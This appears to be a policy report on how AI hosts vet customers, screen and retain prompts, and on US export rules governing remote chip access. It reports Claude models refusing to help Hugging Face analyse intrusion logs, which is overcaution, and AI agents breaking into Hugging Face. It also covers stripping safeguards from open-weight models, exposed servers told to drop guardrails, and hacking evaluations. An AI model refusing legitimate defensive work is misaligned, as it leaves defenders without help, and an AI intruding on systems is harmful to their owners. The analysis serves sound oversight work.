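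Proving which model ran doesn't show whether the customer used it for harm. A host could prove that it ran Kimi K3 at the promised precision for someone who was using it to break into a hospital's network. Enclaves can make abuse harder to detect, because they can prevent the host from reading customers' prompts. The host could run an automatic filter inside the enclave and include it in the measurement, so that customers know what the filter does. But the filter would check only the text of each request, and the host would still have to find out who the customer is.

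## How providers screen users and respond to misuse

A host can serve the right model from secure machines and still sell access to people who write ransomware. Developers who place closed models with a host rely on it to enforce their usage rules, and governments want to know whether it would notice a dangerous customer. Ordinary customers are also affected, because the controls used to catch criminals determine who may read customers' prompts and whether a false alarm can cut off their service.

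### Before the first request

Opening an account can require very little information. Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models, mentions an email address, a user name and billing information in its May 2026 terms. It accepts customers as young as 13 where local rules allow.

Anthropic asks some users to prove who they are. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the user shows a physical passport or other government photo ID to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. The process typically takes less than five minutes and prevents a banned user from returning simply with a new email address. The privacy drawback is that a contractor, Persona, holds a picture of the user's ID. Anthropic can look at it, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't keep a copy. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that such checks may make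 a service harder to use and lead some users to leave. The check also establishes only who was in front of the camera at the time, and that person can later sell the login or have it stolen.

Payment details help a little in identifying users. Together AI requires a valid payment method and charges an opening balance in advance, and customers who pay by bank transfer have to wait until the money arrives. These rules mainly protect the company from unpaid bills, but a card also gives investigators a name to start from, although a stolen card gives them the victim's name.

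Checks on organisations are harder to cheat. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the company's restrictions on hacking-related work for approved users. Applicants must give their organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and firms that test other people's defences must add evidence that Anthropic can look up, such as an entry in a public register. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old. This rule excludes newly created shell companies, but it also excludes honest new firms, and it doesn't stop someone who steals an employee's login at an approved firm.

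Hosts can also limit how much a new account may use. When British and American government testers set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, they allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens. If a host limited new accounts to two million tokens a day, an attempt that used all 100 million would take 50 days. An attacker with 50 accounts could finish in one day, unless the host noticed that the accounts belonged together. Most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found ran on software that pools access keys in this way. The limit would also restrict a legitimate start-up on its launch day. An established company's account already has a high limit, which makes it more valuable to steal.

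### Screening, logs and suspension

Software has to do most of the monitoring once customers start sending requests. A classifier estimates what kind of harm, if any, a prompt or reply involves, and gives a confidence level for that estimate. AWS said in the June 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it used classifiers to find harmful content and to identify customers who repeatedly broke the rules.

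Classifiers catch openly harmful requests, even from stolen accounts, because they check the text rather than the sender. But an intruder and the person investigating the intrusion can send identical text, and an attacker can split a job into steps that each look like ordinary programming. When many people share a resold account, each person's pattern is also harder to see. If a host handles ten million requests a day and its classifiers wrongly flag one in a thousand, it has 10,000 harmless requests to block or review each day.

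After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI claimed that the safeguards it uses in production would have identified the activity as unsafe. That is mildly encouraging, but OpenAI was judging those safeguards against an attack it already knew about.

Logs let a provider review weeks of requests that seemed innocent individually, but staff, hackers and courts may also be able to read them. In June, AWS promised that it didn't store prompts on Bedrock and that no person would review them. By October, AWS was keeping all traffic to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, and its staff might read whatever the classifiers flagged. For OpenAI's closed models, it kept only flagged traffic, for automated analysis, and it exempted OpenAI's open-weight models. Some large customers could temporarily avoid retention. AWS says it doesn't share the retained text with the models'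 developers. Customers should check this against the data-sharing setting that AWS documented in June. Smaller clouds pass on the same conditions. DigitalOcean, for example, tells its customers that the Fable models require 30 days of retention.

Together AI customers can turn on zero data retention in their privacy settings, which stops the company from storing prompts and replies once it has processed them. Together AI can still look for abuse in technical records such as usage statistics, but those don't include what the customer typed. Fireworks AI doesn't log prompts sent to open models by default, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Not keeping prompts helps protect sensitive data, such as medical claims that an insurer wants summarised, but makes it harder to work out afterwards what an attacker did. A thief who took over an account could presumably turn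 on zero data retention, so a host should tell the account's owner whenever that setting changes.

Suspension is the quickest way to stop a known abuser, but it also does more damage than any other control when the provider is wrong. AWS may first email the customer to ask what it is doing, and may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply. Together AI says it will take reasonable steps to give written notice. A warning is fair to an honest customer but gives a criminal time to move. It may also alert the owner of a stolen account, unless the thief has changed the email address. Suspending a resold account cuts off everyone who shares it, while the abuser moves to the reseller's next account.

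Reporting misuse outside the company can stop an abuser from starting again with another provider. AWS may report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, but it describes no equivalent routine for hacking or weapons. In June it said it might share classifier statistics, but not prompts, with a model's developer, so the developer could learn how much misuse there was. Reports also carry a privacy risk, because a mistaken one can follow an innocent customer from provider to provider, and a report about a stolen account may name the victim.

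| Control | AWS (Bedrock) | Together AI | Anthropic (cyber programme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before access | An AWS account; the developer's approval too for special cyber access | Email address, billing details, prepaid balance | Photo ID or business registration; proof of security work for higher tiers |
| Screening | Automated, with possible human review for two Claude models | The company "may monitor" use | Automated, adjusted to the tier, normally with human review of flags |
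| Keeping prompts | Up to 30 days for some closed models | The customer can turn storage off | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption |
| Suspension | For breaking the rules or not answering questions | For a breach, a credible risk of harm or a legal duty | At Anthropic's discretion if it sees violations |
| Outside involvement | Reports of apparent child abuse material | None promised in its terms | The US government helps review applications for the top tier |

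These entries come from the companies' own documents, so they show which powers each company has reserved, not how often it uses them. Together AI's less extensive rules also have an innocent explanation, since most of its customers can get the same models from a rival within minutes, and many chose open weights because they wanted less supervision.

### Verified access for cyber work

Anthropic and OpenAI deal with the classifier's main weakness by checking who users are and then relaxing the filter for them. In April 2026 they disagreed about how many people should get this looser filter. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was opening its cyber tools to a wider group of verified users. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's position by letting independent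 researchers apply for the lowest tier of its programme, which includes newer Mythos models.

That tier, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and similar work, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that break into systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things, in every tier.

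OpenAI set up two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red, in August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that trusted defenders need frontier models before attackers deploy such tools at scale. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, although the flagship GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards in that tier. Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can't apply for Red, and OpenAI says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval for either tier.

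Approved accounts are a target for thieves, so OpenAI and Anthropic have added protections. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, a small device for signing in, and disables password login on their accounts. Anthropic concentrates on API keys, the passwords that software uses. Under Defense Access these keys had to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic no longer allows them. Anthropic also caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25. An organisation that exceeds its cap in Anthropic's developer console loses the special access in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

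These measures are much less effective against an approved user who runs requests for somebody else. OpenAI forbids users to resell access or pass it on. Anthropic lets a security firm work for clients if it gets separate approval and the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. Both companies would have to detect breaches of these rules from the traffic. Anthropic relies on an organisation's word that it meets some of the other conditions, including background checks on its staff.

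Eligibility for Anthropic's programme also depends on the host. On Bedrock, the programme is open only to organisations exempt from data retention, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flagged requests that Anthropic normally requires. AWS does provide for human review for the Fable models, but the programme doesn't include them.

### The logs that hosted models wouldn't read

Strict screening also blocks defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the July attack, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable refused to help, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

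Hugging Face reported that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that the staff used instead, did in hours what would usually have taken days. The model ran on the company's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never went to another company. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack.

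OpenMined suggests a narrower remedy. If Hugging Face had been able to prove that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was analysing them, the provider could have made an exception for that task alone. This would be better than relying on a classifier to infer the sender's intentions, but OpenMined is still testing the technology.

Verified access is a cruder version that exists today. Anthropic's Defense Access covers incident response, but a two-day wait for approval is long in an emergency. The agents were in Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, so a company that applied only after discovering such an attack might be approved after the intruder had left. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked, and it would keep a copy of the logs by default. Many other defenders have had similar trouble with frontier models,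 according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### How much Kimi K3 helps an attacker

GLM-5.2 was as available to attackers as to Hugging Face, and within weeks Moonshot released a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

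In the main test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave each model a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to take over the rest. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

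One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was also easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and the designers had deliberately left a route an attacker could use. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

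They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, making the target run code of the attacker's choosing, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the other models' because it is based on this one benchmark.

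The most important result for a host is that K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, so nobody had to remove them first. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A criminal with an ordinary account might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable model that refuses. Price would not be much of an obstacle, since an attempt would have cost $1,500 even if Moonshot had billed all 100 million tokens at its output rate of $15 per million.

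### When only the host can refuse

Other open-weight models refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain them to comply. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that even training designed to resist tampering fails within minutes when someone retrains the model on a few dozen examples. In AISI's research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removing dangerous material from the training data was more than ten times as effective against later retraining as defences added afterwards. But only the developer can do this, before release, and it may be poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

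On a standard endpoint, customers can't alter the weights or switch off the host's filter. But they can use other services to run a model whose refusals have been removed. Together AI lets customers retrain models and run their own, and a neocloud's tenant can install any software. The developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the host may be the only party left that can stop its misuse.

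Counter-terrorism specialists have proposed that inference providers make proportionate checks on customers who run models stripped of their safeguards at scale. They don't specify what counts as scale or which checks would be proportionate. A host could start by putting a few hundred plainly harmful questions to every model that a customer uploads or retrains, which would cost very little. If the model answered nearly all of them and the customer was using it heavily, the host could ask who the customer was and what the model was for. Security researchers and content moderators would have good answers, but they would have to disclose this information to a company they may have chosen for its privacy.

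Others would put more of the duty on developers. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance told Reuters, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, that responsibility is shared once a model is public, but that its developer should still anticipate foreseeable harms and supply tools to reduce them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models for hacking, bioweapons and loss-of-control risks before they reach the US market, and withdrawing any that later prove unsafe. Withdrawal would still depend on the hosts, because it wouldn't delete downloaded copies and in practice would mean ordering providers to stop serving the model. The AI industry is wary of stricter measures, and in the summer of 2026, 179 companies asked the US government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models and called for "proportionate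 safeguards".

Customers whom a careful host turns away can go elsewhere. A provider in a permissive country could offer K3 with its safeguards removed to anyone with an account, and checks by American or European hosts would not prevent this. Customers who wanted to run K3 privately would usually have to rent a cluster, which gives another provider a chance to question them. (The law treats customers who rent very large amounts of computing power separately.) Checks by hosts are therefore most useful for the largest models and do little about small ones that run on a single good computer. As small models improve, these checks will become less useful overall.

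### Machines outside any vetting

Some of those private machines are open to strangers. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Normally only that computer can reach it, but changing one setting exposes it to the internet. In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published *Silent Brothers*, a survey conducted with the internet-scanning company Censys. It counted 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries over 293 days.

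The stable population was much smaller. More than a third of the machines appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. Over 48% of the machines advertised tool calling, so a stranger might be able to make them run code or contact other systems as well as write text. SentinelLABS considers this the most severe risk. The stranger would pay nothing and face no monitoring, and if the machine was on a home connection, the traffic would appear to come from an ordinary household.

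At least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, were running standard instructions that told the model to drop its guardrails. The researchers treat this count as a minimum because they could see only some of the instructions. Reuters reported that instructions were visible for roughly a quarter of the models, and that 7.5% of the visible ones could enable harm. The 0.1% and 7.5% figures describe how people had set up the machines and don't measure how often criminals used them, although a SentinelOne executive told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal".

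The survey supports the objection that people can avoid vetted hosts, at least for small models. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is at least 200 times larger. By one classification, the researchers couldn't identify the network type of nearly a fifth of the machines, which makes it hard to find anyone to complain to. But 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which know who pays for each machine and can switch it off. A vetter can reasonably ask a cloud company whether it looks for exposed model servers on its own network.

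### Questions to put to a provider

Published policies list many things that a provider "may" do, so a vetter should ask what it has done in the past three months and request an example with the names removed.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| What do you check before someone can use the service? | Separate rules for ordinary use, heavy use and cyber work; who holds ID documents and for how long |
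| How do you find accounts that belong together? | Signals such as shared cards, devices and network addresses; what the provider did about the last group it found |
| How much can a new account use in its first week? | A figure in tokens or dollars, and what a customer must show to raise it |
| Which requests do you screen? | A list of models, including those that customers upload or retrain; measured rates of misses and false alarms |
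| What do you keep, and who can read it? | A period for each model, the staff roles with access, and an alert to the owner when a retention setting changes |
| How quickly can you shut off a stolen account? | A time in minutes, a way to report theft at weekends, and a route for the owner to get service back |
| What do you do about stripped models? | A test for refusals, a level of use that triggers questions, and examples of acceptable purposes |
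| Whom do you tell about serious misuse? | Named contacts at developers and authorities, the threshold for a report, and what customer data goes with it |
| What can a defender do if you block urgent work? | Approval in advance, a person to call, and a decision within hours |

A provider can reasonably keep its exact detection thresholds secret, since publishing them would help people stay just below them. It has less reason to withhold how many accounts it suspended, how many suspensions it reversed, and how long appeals took. A small host won't have a team for all of this, but it should at least be able to identify and contact its heaviest users.

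A customer can test some of a provider's answers itself, for example by creating a spare access key, reporting it stolen on a Saturday night, and timing how long it keeps working.

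## What the law requires providers and their suppliers to know about customers

Most checks that hosts run on their customers are voluntary. The law is stricter about customers who rent a lot of computing power on advanced American chips. Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have required a licence for some of these rentals outside the United States, and a company that sells chips to a foreign data centre has to find out what the data centre knows about its tenants.

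### From bank accounts to rented chips

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules began in banking, because money launderers need accounts. The United States has required banks to keep records for investigators since 1970, and after the attacks of September 2001 it made them verify the identity of anyone who opened an account. A 2016 rule also required them to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer, along with one person who controlled it. Banks report suspicious transactions to an office in the Treasury, which can combine reports from many banks.

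Egan and Heim proposed a similar scheme for computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). US export controls limited who could buy advanced chips, but a company that couldn't buy them could often rent them. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to set a threshold of computing power that would cover the developers of frontier models and almost no one else, and to adjust it as the technology changed. Above the threshold, providers would verify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They saw renting as easier to control than sales, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't easily get back a chip that has left the country.

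The comparison with banks is limited because a bank sees more of what its customers do. It sees the amount and recipient of every payment, which is much of what an investigator wants to know. A cloud company that has verified a customer's name and owners still doesn't know what the customer is computing.

### What a bill shows about a workload

Heim and colleagues addressed that problem in *Governing Through the Cloud* using records that providers already hold. The simplest is the bill, which shows how many chips the customer rented, of which type and for how long.

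Multiplying those figures by the speed of the chip gives an upper limit on the size of the job. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a customer who rents 758 of them for 90 days can perform at most about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Real jobs run well below peak speed, and at 40% of it the total would be about 2.3 × 10^24. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak speed, these chips would take over ten years to reach that figure.

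Other technical records help distinguish training from inference. Training typically keeps a large block of chips busy day and night for weeks, with heavy data traffic between them. Inference activity rises and falls with the number of users, and separate copies of a model exchange little data. The difference is less clear now that developers train models partly by having them generate large numbers of practice answers, which can resemble inference. A customer could also disguise a training job by running dummy calculations or spreading the job over several accounts.

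None of these records shows what a model is for. A model that reads X-rays and one that finds software flaws could produce very similar billing records. Usage data can help a provider decide which customers to question, but the provider still has to ask them what their models are for.

### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for American cloud companies. The companies would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, verify their identities, and identify their beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

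BIS's identity checks were broader than Egan and Heim's scheme in one respect, because they had no threshold of computing power. A foreign student renting one small server would have had to go through them. BIS had the different aim of tracing hackers who rented American servers to hide their location, and a hacker may need only one server.

BIS had not finalised the proposal when Biden left office in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the duty to report on large models. The identity checks rest on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so BIS could still revive them. For now, American cloud providers don't have to follow either part of the proposal.

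### KYC as a condition of selling chips to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first made know-your-customer (KYC) checks a condition of some chip exports to China in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H200. BIS had normally refused licences to export these chips to China and Macau, but under the revision it would consider applications case by case if the exporter met certain conditions, including KYC.

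One condition in the Federal Register text requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. Another condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The cap is fairly easy to check from sales records. Compliance with the KYC condition is harder to check because American officials can't readily inspect a data centre in China, and the exporter may have little evidence beyond the receiving company's own assurances.

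In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, wherever it is, and have needed one since November 2023. The guidance did not settle how the rules apply when the subsidiary rents the chips from somebody else.

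### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS dated its press release 15 November and put the new rule on public display the next day. The rule took effect on publication on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so companies must already comply even though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

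The stated aim of the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to stop companies from countries of concern training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.) The preamble also mentions running such models, which matters for the size of the threshold.

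A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. TPP, total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. A covered company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule applies even if the data centre is in a close ally's territory. BIS considers applications case by case, and the usual exceptions to export licensing don't apply (National Law Review, 2026).

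The same requirement applies to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a foreign country. BIS counts a change of use as a transfer, so a data centre that bought its chips years ago for local customers needs a licence before it starts serving covered companies above the threshold. It needs the licence even if the chips stay where they are and another company imported them.

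Suppose an American server maker receives an order from a data centre in Norway. The server maker must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The checks must cover whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in the listed countries. BIS wants this so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by spinning off a subsidiary.

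The server maker may also have to look beyond the data centre's direct customers. If a Norwegian start-up among them trains or supplies models for a company in Shenzhen, its computing can count as computing for the Shenzhen company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this looking through the direct customer. Even when a sale needs no licence, the server maker must warn the data centre that a later change of use could require one, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

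If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a warning sign that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a prohibited use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping. Knowledge in US export law already includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, but a seller who had asked nothing could plausibly claim to be unaware. The presumption weakens that defence, although sellers can still lose money by asking hard questions.

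Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose or say which prohibition the licence would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. A data centre with a Chinese tenant in December 2026 would be wise to apply anyway.

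**Exclusions.** The licence requirement doesn't apply to computing used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Any system that generates new content doesn't qualify. A data centre might have trouble telling the two apart, because billing records don't show whether a tenant's model ranks products or writes advertisements for them.

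Data centres in the United States are also outside the new control. A chip installed in an American data centre hasn't been exported, so the rule doesn't cover renting it, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese-owned company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the new licence requirement, though sanctions and other laws would still apply. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have required the cloud company to identify that customer. The gap has some logic, since US authorities can reach a provider in Texas much more easily than one in Malaysia, but they may not know when they have a reason to do so.

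BIS added a separate requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that traders will divert chips to prohibited buyers. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there, whatever the chips are for. They don't need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but the supplier must then report to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination that requires a licence, with an exception for dealings among preapproved organisations.

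### Counting to 12 million

A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 can do about 494.75 trillion of these steps per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. A group of 757 H100s has a total TPP of 11,984,824, which is under the threshold, and adding one more brings the total to 12,000,656, which is over it.

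Access is added up across linked data centres, which are sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. BIS also claims that the 2023 control on exports "for" covered companies has always applied where one of them is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the site's computing power. That test depends on the company's share of the computing power, so it can apply to a site far below 12 million TPP.

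The cases below assume that the covered customers use H100s and that the exporter or data centre knows who they are. Each site in the first three rows has 5,000 chips.

| Arrangement | TPP for covered customers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One foreign site gives them 757 chips | 11,984,824 | No licence under the new threshold |
| Two linked foreign sites give them 400 chips each | 12,665,600 | Licence needed |
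| The same two sites, not linked | 6,332,800 at each | No licence under the new threshold |
| A foreign site with 500 chips rents 300 to one covered company | 4,749,600 | Licence needed under BIS's reading of the 2023 control |
| An American site gives them 2,000 chips | 31,664,000 | Outside the new rule |

In the second row, neither site would need a licence on its own.

It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. The National Law Review estimates 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s. Moonshot's reported $150 million contract in Indonesia was for B300s. Even at $10 an hour for each chip, 223 of them would cost less than $20 million a year, so the contract would almost certainly have exceeded the threshold unless it ran for many years. The neocloud would also have needed a licence to import the chips into Indonesia, unless it had an American parent or already had them.

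The limit is low for training. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 758 H100s would need over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the point at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The limit is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP per customer per year that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have exempted, although that rule measured shipments, not access. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally repeals it.

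The 12 million TPP threshold leaves more room for running models. With eight B300s per copy, a covered company could run 27 copies of Kimi K3 without reaching it. A customer renting H100s at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for each would reach it when spending about $1.1 million a month. The checks should therefore rarely affect a small business or a university laboratory, unless it belongs to a group that rents much more.

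Counting chips that many customers share is less straightforward. Suppose an inference provider serves one model from 2,000 H100s in Singapore, and Chinese-owned customers buy a tenth of the tokens. A proportional count attributes 200 chips to them, well below the limit. But BIS set the limit on "access", and any of these customers' requests could go to any of the 2,000 chips, so they arguably have access to all of them. The proportional count seems more sensible, but a provider that relies on it should at least record which customers bought which tokens.

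### Whether BIS can license a service

BIS long held that renting out computing power was outside its export rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned, as WilmerHale quotes it, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

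The November rule largely avoids a direct contradiction by licensing the chips. Export law has always covered what buyers do with goods after they arrive. A machine tool that is legal to sell to a car factory may need a licence if the buyer will use it to make missiles. On this view, a data centre's owner likewise needs permission to use American chips to serve a covered company.

That argument is strongest when a seller ships new chips to a data centre built for Chinese tenants, and weaker when a data centre that has owned its chips for years signs up a new customer. Nothing is exported at that point, and calling the new contract a transfer makes the licence look much like a licence for the service. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended BIS's authority to remote access, and that the bill hasn't become law. An agency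 can seek a new law merely to remove doubt, but opponents will ask why BIS wanted a power it now claims it already had.

BIS's claim about the 2023 control is harder to defend. If renting to a covered company as the main user has required a licence since 2023, a data centre that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may have been breaking the law without knowing it. BIS says companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past arrangements contestable, and the National Law Review mocks them. By disclosing, a company would concede a point it might win in court, but if it stays silent it risks being found out later.

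The rule would be difficult to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedure for reviewing federal agencies' actions. A challenger could still argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the Act. Until such a challenge succeeds, a data centre that needs more American chips has a strong reason to comply, even if its lawyers think the rule is invalid. BIS has no comparable leverage over a data centre that already has all the chips it wants.

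### Hidden owners and divided orders

The KYC questions are broader than the licence requirement. If an AI company has its headquarters in Singapore, no parent company, and a Chinese investor with 30% of the shares, the data centre should find out about that investor and tell its chip supplier. On most law firms' reading, however, the AI company isn't a covered company, because neither it nor a parent has its headquarters in a listed country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies that people in the listed countries own or control. On that reading, the supplier would have to decide whether a 30% stake amounts to control.

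That case is hard even though the company is honest about its owners. A dishonest customer can register a company in Singapore, name a local resident as its owner, and pay the rent with money that comes from China through a third country. The data centre might see a genuine passport and company extract. Better evidence would be where the money comes from, where the customer's staff log in from, and whether the customer can explain why a company with no products needs 700 GPUs. None of this is conclusive, because many real companies in Singapore have foreign money and remote staff.

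A customer can also split its order. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and deliberately splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The provisions on linked data centres serve a similar purpose, but they work best when one operator runs all the sites. If a covered company rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated neoclouds, each provides about 11.1 million TPP, and none can see the total of 33.2 million without the others' records.

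The threshold is easier to evade for inference than for training. Dividing the order would make training inconvenient, because the three groups of chips would have to exchange large amounts of data over long distances. If the customer connected them, they might count as linked, but each neocloud would realise this only if it knew about the connection. For inference, the customer could run separate copies of a model at each site.

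Data centre operators can also lawfully divide their computing. Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest. This could keep an operator below the threshold if the sites really stop sharing work. But if the operator moves one Chinese tenant to a small building of its own, that tenant becomes the main user and BIS's 50% test applies. An operator with many covered tenants might avoid both tests by spreading them thinly over unconnected sites. The rule would allow BIS to prevent this by notifying the company individually that it needs a licence.

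Intermediaries make all of this harder. A data centre may rent to a neocloud, which rents to an inference provider, which sells tokens to a reseller. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle a supplier or operator to the information it needs about its customers' customers. A data centre should fix this at the next renewal by adding a duty on the tenant to disclose changes of ownership and a right to suspend service if the tenant won't answer questions. Contracts won't help if the chain ends in a shadow API whose operator is anonymous.

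### The cost to privacy and trade

Under the November rule, a data centre's information about its customers goes first to a commercial supplier, whereas banks report their suspicions to the government. The supplier may want the information for other reasons. A list of who rents how many GPUs would be valuable to a chip company's sales staff, and even more valuable to a chip company that owned a rival hosting service, as Nvidia will if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

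The data centre could limit the damage by having an independent auditor examine the customer records and report only whether any customer had owners in the listed countries. BIS expects "sufficient information", and such a report might be enough for a low-risk site. A cautious seller could still insist on customers' names, since it bears the risk if BIS later finds the report insufficient.

The duty concerns customers' identity and ownership, so it doesn't by itself require anyone to read prompts. The provisions on indirect access push hosts to look further, because a host can't tell from a start-up's company registration whether it is training a model for someone in Shenzhen. Asking what a job is for and comparing the answer with usage data would be much less intrusive than inspecting the customer's data.

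European data centres face an extra difficulty when the owners are individuals. EU data protection law lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or national law. A German data centre therefore couldn't rely on the American rule to justify passing an owner's name to its chip supplier, and would have to show that it had a legitimate interest in doing so. Checking the name may also have become harder in 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners on privacy grounds.

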